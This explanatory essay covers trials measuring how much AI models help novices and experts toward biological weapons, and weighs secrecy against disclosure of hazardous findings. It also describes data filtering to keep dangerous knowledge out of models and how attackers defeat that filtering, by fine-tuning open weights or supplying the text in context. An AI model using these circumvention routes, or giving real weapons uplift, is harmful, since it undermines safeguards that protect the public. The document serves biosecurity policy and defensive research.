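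Together they suggest that models available in 2025 helped novices a good deal with finding and using technical information, but rather less with practical work. Nobody appears to have published a finished laboratory trial of models released in 2026. In November 2026 Reflection, the developer of the Beam model, said in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its own laboratory trials for more capable models were at an early stage. The best evidence about practical work is therefore more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

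Both teams judged their findings worth publishing, even though the findings give a would-be attacker some idea of what models are good for. Hong and colleagues consulted a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered the risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. Zhang and colleagues accepted that showing how far models help novices could create an attention hazard, but argued that concealing it would leave governments and developers unprepared. They published combined results and left out details that would aid misuse.

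### Trials inside AI companies

Developers run their own trials to decide which safeguards a model needs. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave two groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 participants, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. In July 2025 the institute listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

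According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), plans written with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, plus or minus 13 percentage points, against 25% for the control group, a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic had set 2.8 times the control score as the level that would call for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Plans written with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times the control score. All the participants who used Opus 4 still made critical errors.

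Opus 4's measured improvement fell short of the threshold, but the trial was too small to show that the true improvement did. Even if the control group's 25% were exact, a score 13 points lower would give an improvement of 2 times, and a score 13 points higher about 3 times. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. This was reasonable, since wrongly leaving them out could have been much worse than applying them unnecessarily.

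A threshold set as a ratio also depends on how well the control group does. If the control group had scored 36%, even perfect plans could not have reached 2.8 times its score. A company could therefore make the same threshold harder or impossible to cross, without changing the model, by recruiting better-informed people or giving the control group better tools. Anthropic reported the scores as well as the ratio, which lets readers notice this.

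Anthropic did not repeat the Opus 4 trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It said that any model as capable as Opus 4 would get ASL-3 safeguards without a trial, and that it saved the expensive trials for weaker models whose classification was in doubt. That makes sense if the trials are only meant to choose between two levels of protection. But it also means no longer measuring how much more the models help people, at a time when this is becoming more important to know.

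Later in 2026 the company tested people using Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, in a trial about writing virology protocols. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's own account, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the best-performing group with the model. People using Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. The drop in errors is useful to know alongside the scores, because a written plan can gain marks for completeness even if a single remaining error would make it useless.

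A small study can easily lead to a stronger conclusion than it supports, as happened with Reflection's trial of Beam. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous historical virus, with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Specialists had listed 14 things that a sound plan should contain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model offers novices material help, but the trial was too small to tell the two models apart, so it can't establish that both are harmless. One participant's result was also far from the others, and there was no internet-only group for comparison.

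### Help for beginners and help for experts

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, sets separate thresholds for the danger from beginners and the danger from well-resourced teams. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of that kind.

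Anthropic says it can't be fully confident that Mythos 5 passes the threshold for beginners, but it treats the model as though it does and applies the corresponding safeguards. It takes the same approach to Claude Opus 5 and, according to summaries that Anthropic (2026) published in the autumn, to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. For Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, it relied on automated tests alone. Anthropic makes a milder judgement in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, that the model gives limited, though uncertain, help to actors who otherwise lack the ability. None of these judgements, including "treated as CB-1", is a finding that beginners have succeeded at the work using the model.

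Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 does not reach the threshold for helping well-resourced teams, but calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances, and may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic still places the model below the threshold because it is weak at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes. The company restricts the model's biology research abilities in the version for general use and gives vetted users fuller access.

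Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how the company words the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant actors and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may significantly help such actors without meeting the new definition. The new definition is more specific, which is an advantage because almost any good research tool helps researchers significantly. But a team that already has several experts may gain a great deal from a model that replaces none of them, and the new definition doesn't count that gain.

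The evidence about experts comes from very small exercises. In one, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported that the model helped its users significantly, but one unusually able or unlucky chemist in a comparison group of three could change the result considerably. In another, five teams of three people, each including a biologist with a doctorate, worked on scenarios for a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high help at most stages, but no team produced a plan without critical gaps.

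A third exercise used a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease, to test whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Six biologists, three of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using language models. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease expert produced better plans than any of the pairs with one. Anthropic considers this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model can replace scarce expertise. The pairs had 16 hours, and reviewers guessed that similar plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Because every pair had the model, the exercise can't measure how much the model improved anyone's work. The result does suggest that expertise in plant disease mattered less than usual when people had the model, but with three pairs on each side, ordinary differences in ability could also explain the ranking.

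MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, asks Anthropic to enlarge its tests with people, develop new ones with third parties, and commission independent risk assessments. Larger trials of trained people would be particularly useful because helping a few biologists can add more danger than helping many novices. The volunteers in the best public trial were all novices. Trained people are harder to recruit and cost more, but a larger share of them would finish difficult tasks, so a trial could measure an effect with fewer participants.

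### Asking experts to put numbers on the risk

Trials with volunteers can't directly show how many people a model might harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) instead asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with good records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. The table gives the experts' median estimates.

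| Assumption | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include keeping the most capable models' weights closed, protecting the models against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and requiring companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The estimates are opinions about measures that nobody had tried together, so they are better evidence that experts think the safeguards are worthwhile than that the safeguards would work this well.

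Most of the experts thought that models would not match the leading virologists on the test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied that the yearly risk had reached 1.5%. But experts who expected this ability in the 2030s may have imagined a world where AI was far more advanced in every other way too, so their estimate may not apply to a model that merely does well on the test.

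A later survey supports this caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about the laboratory trial before its results were known. Models had passed the virology test by then, but the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the respondents were different and the definition was slightly wider, covering economic damage of $1 trillion as well as 100,000 deaths. Still, if most specialists thought that passing the test raised the risk fivefold, the median should have risen at least somewhat.

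This time the forecasts were too high. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, and generalist forecasters with strong records were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%. Specialists had underestimated how soon a model would pass a written test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. Virologists may forget how hard their routine work was to learn, though the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them could be partly luck.

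After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked how people would estimate the risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate was then 0.7%, so the forecasters thought a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would roughly double the risk from the original 0.3%. That is plausible, since novices are only some of the people who might cause an outbreak, and the definition also includes accidents.

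Most respondents expected only slow progress if the trial were repeated, with 7% of the model group succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If they are right, the next trial will need to be much larger or to measure progress through the individual steps, because a group of 77 is too small to reliably distinguish 7% from the 5.2% who succeeded in 2025.

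## Judging whether secrecy or disclosure helps attackers more

Suppose the invented team runs a trial large enough to detect a modest effect and finds that the model gets many beginners past one step. Some people argue that secrecy about a danger like this helps attackers more than defenders, even though it looks cautious. They say a capable attacker will find the weakness alone, while the developers, regulators and researchers who might have dealt with it never hear of it. Lewis and colleagues accept that this can happen. People who don't know about a danger are more likely to cause an accident and less able to respond when somebody else means harm.

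Whether secrecy or disclosure helps attackers more depends largely on how soon attackers would make the discovery themselves and how soon defenders could act on it. Both vary widely between fields, so a rule that works in one may do harm in another.

### The lesson from software

The argument is most familiar in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the company that makes it, waits, and then publishes. The prospect of publication pushes the company to write a patch, a change to the code that fixes the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a company can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since finding one is normally easier than making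 a scientific discovery.

Advocates of open-source software favour disclosure, while military planners rely on secrecy. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain how both groups could be right by asking how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Open-source advocates assume that it helps attackers little and defenders a lot, and military planners assume the reverse. Part of the difference comes from how often an attacker can try. A hidden defence works best against the first attack, but hackers can probe a widely sold program repeatedly with little effort and learn from each failure, so they soon discover its secrets.

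Swire's distinction separates two kinds of information that a study of language models might reveal. A gap in a chatbot's safeguards resembles a software flaw because people can keep putting questions to the chatbot, so others will probably find the gap. Secrecy about a difficult step in laboratory work could last much longer, because each attempt may take weeks and use up materials, and the person may never learn why it failed.

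Even in software, quick repair is becoming less certain. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that about 50 organisations using Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Anthropic said that software security was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, not by how fast they could find them. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for governments and companies to coordinate repairs and invest in automating them. If attackers have similar models, secrecy will protect less because they will find more flaws by themselves. But publishing a flaw is also more dangerous when nobody will patch it for months.

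### Shevlane and Dafoe's model

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were applying the lesson from software without checking whether it fitted AI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the larger versions in case people used them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding was futile, and one of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay of about a month that is common before a software flaw is disclosed.

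To judge whether a disclosure favours attackers or defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another. If not, the next question is whether attackers could understand a publication and apply it. The same questions apply to defenders, who may already know about the problem. The remaining questions are how many more people would work on a defence after the disclosure, whether an effective defence is possible, and how easily it would spread to everyone who needs it.

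Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not skilled enough to make it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This helps explain the rule from Lewis and colleagues that easy discoveries are safer to share when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated than when they are many and unsophisticated. Sophisticated attackers could make such discoveries themselves. The rule needs qualifying, however, because unskilled attackers are a reason for secrecy only if they could use the finding.

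Each part of a publication helps a different group of people. A new scientific idea helps people who could almost have thought of it themselves, working code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one. A team can therefore change who benefits by choosing what to include.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and ask researchers which decision they would want the whole field to make. If every group publishes because it expects the others to, the field publishes findings that most of its members might have preferred to withhold. Their question works well for testing a general policy, but it is less useful to a team that knows a rival's paper will appear next week.

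Fields differ most in whether a defence exists. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in large buildings, where one key opens every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so learning how to make one may not lead to any protection. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

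Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI often resembled these cases more than software did. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up and can't be patched. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls, and some genuine callers would be flagged. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not measure that fraction, and they left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion supports judging each case individually rather than adopting general secrecy.

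For the invented team, the answer depends on the model. If people can use the model only through the developer's website, the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once, as a software company does with a patch. If the model has open weights, the developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so the finding is more like the weakness in the locks. The comparison with software is imperfect even for a closed model, because a list of the steps where beginners need help would still be useful to someone working with a different model.

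### Counting exposed years

Suppose a researcher discovers a weakness. If the researcher publishes it, attackers learn of it at once and defenders need two years to fix it, so the weakness is exposed (known to attackers but not yet fixed) for two years.

If the researcher keeps quiet, few people work on the problem and the fix takes eight years. At the start of each year, attackers who have not yet found the weakness have a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that they know about it is therefore 10% in the first year, 19% in the second and 57% by the eighth. Adding up the chances for all eight years gives the expected number of exposed years:

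(1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.9²) + … + (1 − 0.9⁸) ≈ 2.9

Disclosure is better here because it leads to two years of exposure, compared with 2.9 under secrecy. If defenders would need six years to fix the weakness even after publication, secrecy is better, with less than half as much exposure as disclosure. But if attackers' chance of finding the weakness also rises to 30% a year, secrecy leads to about 5.8 years of exposure, nearly as much as disclosure.

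| Attackers' yearly chance of discovery | Exposed years under secrecy | If a fix takes 2 years after disclosure | If a fix takes 6 years after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.8 | Secrecy is slightly better | Secrecy is much better |
| 10% | 2.9 | Disclosure is better | Secrecy is much better |
| 30% | 5.8 | Disclosure is much better | Secrecy is slightly better |

The 5.7% in the first row is a real figure for software, from a RAND study of a private collection of flaws still unknown to the software's makers. Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives it as the yearly chance that someone else would find and disclose one of these flaws. The average flaw remained undisclosed for 6.9 years. The Intercept (2017) reported that the share found by others rose to 40% over the collection's full 14 years, and that Jason Healey of Columbia University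 objected that the researchers could count only discoveries that became public. Defenders worry about criminals and foreign governments, who usually keep the flaws they find secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher figure, with other people rediscovering 12.7% of the flaws in their data. This ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system, though these shares cover different periods and are not yearly rates.

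In the example, secrecy and a two-year fix are equally good when the yearly chance of discovery is about 6.4%. Published estimates for software fall above and below that figure, so specialists who agree on everything else could still reasonably disagree about whether to disclose. Biological discoveries are usually harder to make, which favours secrecy, but fixes such as new vaccines may also take longer.

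The example so far treats attackers as a single group, but disclosure may also equip people who would never have found the weakness. Suppose one group could discover it and four others could only use it. Publication exposes defenders to five groups for the two years a fix takes, or ten group-years, while secrecy exposes them to one group for an expected 2.9 years. Disclosure would then be better only if the fix took less than seven months. But if the first group immediately shared its discovery with the others, secrecy would result in about 14 group-years of exposure, and disclosure would be better again. The analyst therefore needs to know both how many groups there are and whether they cooperate.

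Secrecy also doesn't have to slow the fix. If the researcher could privately tell the people who must act, and they needed the same two years, the expected exposure to the first group would be only 0.29 years. This is why software researchers warn the company first, and it is the main appeal of controlled sharing. Controlled sharing fails when there are too many people to tell in confidence, or when they ignore the warning.

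### The botulinum toxin that was not new

Secrecy can also keep out the people who could test a threat, as it did with a botulinum toxin that looked more dangerous in 2013 than it proved to be. Scientists led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health found the toxin in a sample from a baby with botulism. It appeared to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, and the team called it type H. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case terrorists use it. The available antitoxins did not seem to work against type H.

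Arnon's team described the toxin in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* in October 2013 but left out its genetic sequence, fearing that someone could use it to make the toxin. The journal waived its usual rule that authors must deposit such sequences in a public database and, according to Scientific American, planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. An expert who reviewed the paper for the journal agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but objected to publishing without it because the paper would then be of little value to medicine or biodefence. The reviewer suggested waiting a year or two for countermeasures and then publishing everything, which would also have delayed the warning about the toxin.

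Arnon also kept the bacteria that made the toxin. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked him for a sample in 2011 and received it in January 2014. At a meeting in May 2012, officials from several agencies asked for the bacteria so that they could test stockpiled treatments and experimental vaccines. That September, an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote that he would "simply declare defeat" if the talks remained unproductive.

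Researchers outside the government were also denied access. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School told NPR that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnosis, because laboratories could not otherwise identify patients poisoned by the new toxin. When Rummel asked for it, Arnon suggested that he search the internet for Iran and botulinum. Eric Johnson, who had studied these toxins for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that without access to the materials, nobody could judge whether the toxin was new. The editors replied that they had expected Arnon's team to share its strains and data with reputable scientists.

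Federal officials had not asked for the sequence to remain secret. The California department told reporters that they had, then withdrew the claim in April 2014. A senior federal adviser had written to Arnon in January 2013 to support publishing the findings.

Other scientists eventually obtained the bacteria and found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. The public radio station KRCU (2014) reported that Robert Tauxe of the CDC did not think it posed a new threat. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014. Johnson co-wrote *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H*, which reported the full tests the following June and showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The lead author, Susan Maslanka, told the infectious disease news service CIDRAP that the California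 team might have used an older and weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm. Paul Keim, a former chair of the government's biosecurity advisory board, approved of publishing the warning without the sequence and of sending the bacteria only to vetted laboratories. But he thought those laboratories could have received the bacteria sooner, perhaps before the papers appeared, and that Arnon's team could have shared the sequence in confidence. Because it didn't, other scientists had to work out the sequence again. The California department replied that it had seen no immediate threat and had chosen to proceed carefully.

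Keim's lesson fits the facts better. The CDC needed a sample of the bacteria, and publishing the sequence was not the only way to help it or the outside specialists. The case may not have added any exposed years, as the earlier example used the term, because there is no sign that an attacker had the toxin. But it left the government unsure for more than two years whether its antitoxin worked. If the antitoxin had failed, work on a replacement would have started late.

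The possible harm from toxin H was also limited. Lewis and colleagues describe the worst case as a new weapon of terror that attackers would have struggled to use on a large scale. They contrast it with the Australian mouse virus study, where the worst case was a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop. They argue that the reasons for disclosure must be stronger when the possible harm is so great. The exposed-years calculation doesn't support this by itself, because greater harm makes a year of exposure worse under either policy. The better argument for requiring stronger reasons is that publication is irreversible. But some experts credited the mouse virus paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

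### When a model can read the literature

Researchers have long had an option between publicizing a danger and hiding it, which is to publish a finding in a specialist journal without pointing out how someone might misuse it. This gives some protection because jargon puts off untrained readers, the relevant facts are scattered across many papers, and tacit knowledge seldom appears in print. Lewis and colleagues, who call this "security by obscurity", warned in 2018 that it might not last as science became more accessible. Swire had already noted in 2004 that search engines were making more information effectively public.

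Language models weaken this protection further, because they can explain the jargon and combine the scattered results. The Goldilocks zone suggests that this does not necessarily make obscurity useless or justify publishing openly. The table divides 1,000 imaginary would-be attackers by what they could do with a particular finding.

| | Can't use the finding | Can use it but not discover it | Can discover it alone |
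|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| A model that explains papers | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| A model that can also make the discovery | 100 | 100 | 800 |

Publication equips only the people in the middle column. A model that explains papers raises their number from 90 to 300, so publication becomes more dangerous even though secrecy now protects against fewer people. Publication becomes less important only when a model can make the discovery for most attackers, and by then the danger comes mainly from the model. In the trials, 2025 models helped novices much more with technical questions than with laboratory work, which suggests that the middle row may describe written information more closely. Newer models may have moved some findings towards the bottom row.

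AI models also help defenders. A health official can ask one to explain an obscure paper as easily as an attacker can, and may recognise a danger that specialists hadn't mentioned. But understanding a weakness sooner doesn't shorten the time it takes to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, so whether it leads to a defence depends on the later questions in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

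If models are making dangerous information less obscure, developers might restore some of that obscurity by leaving dangerous subjects out of a model's training data. People could still read the published papers, but the model would not have learned from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea for open-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on all the data. For the others, they first removed documents related to the WMDP benchmark's biology questions, which stand in for more dangerous knowledge. In the full two-stage filter, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, and a small language model then checked whether each flagged document was about the unwanted subject. The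 strictest version removed every flagged document without the second check, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

On questions about the unwanted subject, the filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge answers without seeing the alternatives side by side. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general knowledge. The filtered models still did worse on the subject after up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what methods applied after training had withstood. Those methods tend to suppress knowledge that is still in the model, whereas a filtered model has to learn it.

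The durability depends on the attacker's resources. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much for someone who already has the skill and equipment to alter a model. They think collecting good training text might be the greater obstacle, and note that producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of AI in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They found that filtering out viral proteins moderately reduced what the models could do with them, but that people with modest resources and the right data could restore those abilities.

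Filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model was only as good at the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the effect grew with model size. But that model was far smaller than commercial models. So were the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues say could not compete with other open models of similar size.

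The most important limit of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. One method applied after training, which disrupts how a model processes the unwanted subject, stopped models from using the supplied text and worked well alongside filtering. No combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

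O'Brien and colleagues are somewhat reassured that a person who can find a document with a search tool could read it without the model. This is true of their test, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. It is less reassuring for real papers, which may be full of jargon and contain only part of an answer. The test doesn't show whether a filtered model can explain and combine such papers, the ability that would make obscurity less protective. If a filtered model can do this, filtering would protect mainly against people who don't know which documents to look for.

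O'Brien and colleagues released their models but not the documents they had filtered out. Most of those documents were presumably already public, but they were scattered among hundreds of millions of others, and publishing the filtered set would have made them much easier to find. The invented team's notes on where beginners fail would need similar care. If the team put them on a public website, a developer could leave them out of a model's training data, but a model with a search tool could still find them and explain them to a beginner.

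## Choosing who decides, and when

The hypothetical team may keep private its notes on where beginners fail, but that protects nobody if another group runs a similar trial and posts everything online. The trial needs only a language model, some volunteers and ordinary laboratory tasks, so several universities could run one at about the same time without knowing about each other. Every team would have to withhold its notes to keep the information from attackers.

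### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that publishing would do more harm than good, and that each team, thinking carefully and alone, has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If n teams make up their minds independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each team holding a hazardous finding has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one team does so is 5% for one team, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. The risk rises even though no team has become less careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compared it to an auction, where the bidder who most overestimates the value of the goods tends to win and overpay, because the team that most overestimates the value of publishing decides for everyone.

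In their model, each agent sees the true value of an action plus a random error. If the action does harm as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), a single agent will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The curse is strongest in borderline cases, since somebody will nearly always misjudge a mildly harmful action, while few people misjudge a disastrous one.

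Everyone in the model wants only the common good, but real scientists also want credit for their discoveries, so they may publish more often than the model predicts. This is hard to check against history because people who hold back usually leave no record. Lewis and colleagues report that after the Australian mousepox study, stories circulated about other researchers who had obtained a surprising and potentially hazardous result, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing.

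### Remedies, and the opposite error

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, enough that the group as a whole acts no more often than it should. The agents could do this by sharing their data and reasoning until they agree. With hazardous information, this can defeat its own purpose, because telling every group that might publish already discloses the information widely. The hypothetical team may not even know who the other groups are.

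An agent can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to the others. Its decision to publish matters only if all the others have decided against publishing, so it should judge the benefit on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. Under some simple assumptions about the errors in these estimates, each of two agents should publish only if its estimated benefit exceeds about half the size of a typical error. With four agents, the threshold rises to the size of a typical error.

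The last remedy is for agents to defer to the group when they act, even if they still disagree. The agents can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or let one member decide for all. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on guidelines. If a vote is impossible, each agent can imagine one and go ahead only if it expects a majority to approve.

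The table applies their model to four teams. The harm from the harmful release is as large as a typical error in judging it, and the useful release does an equal amount of good.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful release happens | Chance that the useful release happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any team may publish | 50% | 99.9% |
| Any team may publish, but each applies the stricter standard for four | 9% | 94% |
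| One team decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Three of the four must approve | 1.4% | 88% |
| All four must approve | 0.06% | 50% |

The stricter standard prevents most harmful releases with little loss of useful ones, even though the teams never communicate. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates harmful releases but also blocks half of the useful ones. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. If twenty reviewers each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful paper, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 64%.

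A veto can still be the right choice when the stakes are very unequal. If harmful and useful releases are equally common and teams misjudge them at the rates in the table, requiring all four teams to approve is better than requiring three only if a harmful release does more than about 28 times as much harm as a useful one does good. That ratio is plausible for a finding that could help somebody start a pandemic, but much less plausible for the percentage of beginners who managed to grow cells.

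### Teams that think alike

The 64% figure holds only if the twenty teams make unrelated mistakes. Scientists in one field read the same papers and talk to one another, so their mistakes are often related. If the twenty teams fall into four camps whose members always agree, the chance that someone publishes is only about 19%, and if all twenty think alike it is 5%. The simple formula therefore overstates the curse in a close-knit field. But consulting colleagues helps less there, because they probably share the team's mistake. The invented team would learn more from a biosecurity specialist and an official than from five other people who run trials of language models.

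A habit of deferring to others can also suppress useful work. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. They reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured Ellsberg. They also accept that their principle would make matters worse where people are already too deferential.

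The suggestion about outsiders is hard to apply to hazardous biology, because outsiders could not judge the information without seeing it. Limiting the vote to people capable of publishing creates a different bias. As Bostrom and colleagues note, some people lack that ability only because they thought the project was a bad idea and never pursued it. A vote among researchers who study misuse would leave out those who avoided the subject because they considered it too dangerous.

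### Four decisions to publish

Four disputes in the life sciences show who has made these decisions. The mousepox researchers had their result before anyone outside the team asked whether to publish it. The Australian government favoured publication, as a warning to others who might make a similar virus by accident.

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had accepted their paper and given reporters advance access when the Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal not to publish it, calling it a road map for terrorists. While the journal held the paper back and the Academy's leaders met with officials, Wein described the danger in the *New York Times*. The Academy then published the paper unchanged, arguing that the information was already public and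 would help defenders, though the department still disagreed.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu lasted longer. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory in the Netherlands had made the virus able to spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion by a different method. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Influenza researchers paused such experiments in January 2012. In March the board examined revised papers and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, judging that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the findings could improve bird flu surveillance.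 Both papers appeared in full within three months.

A team at the University of Alberta synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, with money from a pharmaceutical company that wanted a new vaccine. *Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper. *Science* told the team that it offered too little new biological knowledge to justify the administrative burden of a dual-use review. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after its own committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. By then the World Health Organization had described the work in a report, and newspapers had covered it.

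| Case | Who decided | Stage | Main grounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | The researchers and the Australian government | After the experiment | Others might repeat it by accident | Full publication |
| Milk supply, 2005 | The National Academy of Sciences | After acceptance, with advance copies already out | Already public, and useful to defenders | Full publication after about a month's delay |
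| H5N1, 2011–12 | Two journals, advised by a US government board | After a conference talk and submission | Misuse at first, then the benefits to surveillance | Full publication after months of dispute, and a pause in research of about a year |
| Horsepox, 2018 | *PLOS ONE* and its committee | After news coverage and two rejections | The benefits to vaccine research | Full publication |

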